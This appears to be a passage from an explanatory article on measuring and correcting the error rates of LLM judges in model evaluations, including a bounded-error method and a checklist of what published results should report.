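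The law result shows that a judge can get the difference between two models almost exactly right and still score both badly. Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but only 33% and 31% were correct. It overestimated both models by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled out in the difference.

Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's J for the two workers before sharing a calibration. The values clearly differed in biology but not measurably in mathematics. Even in mathematics, the shared calibration produced a confident lead for Qwen when the workers were practically tied. For a close comparison, an operator should label answers from both workers, even if J doesn't measurably differ between them. If J is low for either worker, using a better judge helps more than using a better formula.

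### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

When labels are scarce, the estimated error rates can be implausible by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, from April 2026, reduces this problem by setting bounds on them. It doesn't need to know the rates exactly, but it does need some human labels, because it calculates the bounds from them:

1. People and the judge both assess a small sample of answers.
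2. For each error rate, a program calculates a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the judge failed 34 of 40 bad answers, its specificity would be between about 0.77 and 0.90.
3. The program then finds the true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explain all the labels and verdicts together, considering only error rates within those ranges.

The ranges narrow as more labels arrive. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, which is roughly the benefit of having 10% more labels. Setting separate bounds for verdicts with different levels of judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. The real-data tests covered toxic comments and unsafe replies, and used small, old worker models.

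If the bounds are wrong, for example because an operator took them from another worker or an old evaluation, more verdicts will make the estimate look more precise without correcting its error. When most answers are good, a wrong sensitivity does the most harm because it applies to most of the answers. The method's gains are largest with few labels, so it suits an operator who can't afford more.

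### What a published result should state

Readers can judge a result only if they know how the judge produced it and how often it was wrong. A report should include:

- the details stored with each verdict, including the exact judge version, prompt and settings, and whether the model accepts a temperature setting;
- the number of verdicts per item, how the operator combined them, and the flip rate;
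- for pairwise verdicts, how the operator ordered the answers and how often swapping them changed the result;
- who labelled the validation sample, how the operator chose it, and how well the labellers agreed with one another;
- the judge's agreement with those people, as a raw percentage and a kappa, and the score of a trivial judge on the same items;
- the sensitivity and specificity for each worker, with intervals;
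- the raw and corrected results, the correction method, and whether each worker had its own labels;
- an interval for every main result, including differences between workers.

For numerical scores, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* also recommends reporting how much too high or too low the judge scores on average, the full distribution of scores, and how many scores cross any threshold that matters.

Fiedler asks authors to say which sources of randomness an interval covers. An interval that reflects only the number of questions, and ignores the small labelled sample or the variation between runs, will be too narrow. Reporting how many labels would have to change to erase a difference also helps. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, changing seven of 600 labels was enough.

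For the two invented workers, A would beat B by 75% to 74% on raw scores alone. A full report would give corrected rates of 73% for A (interval 68% to 79%) and 75% for B (interval 71% to 79%), and would call the comparison a tie. It would also state that the labels came from 200 random answers per worker.
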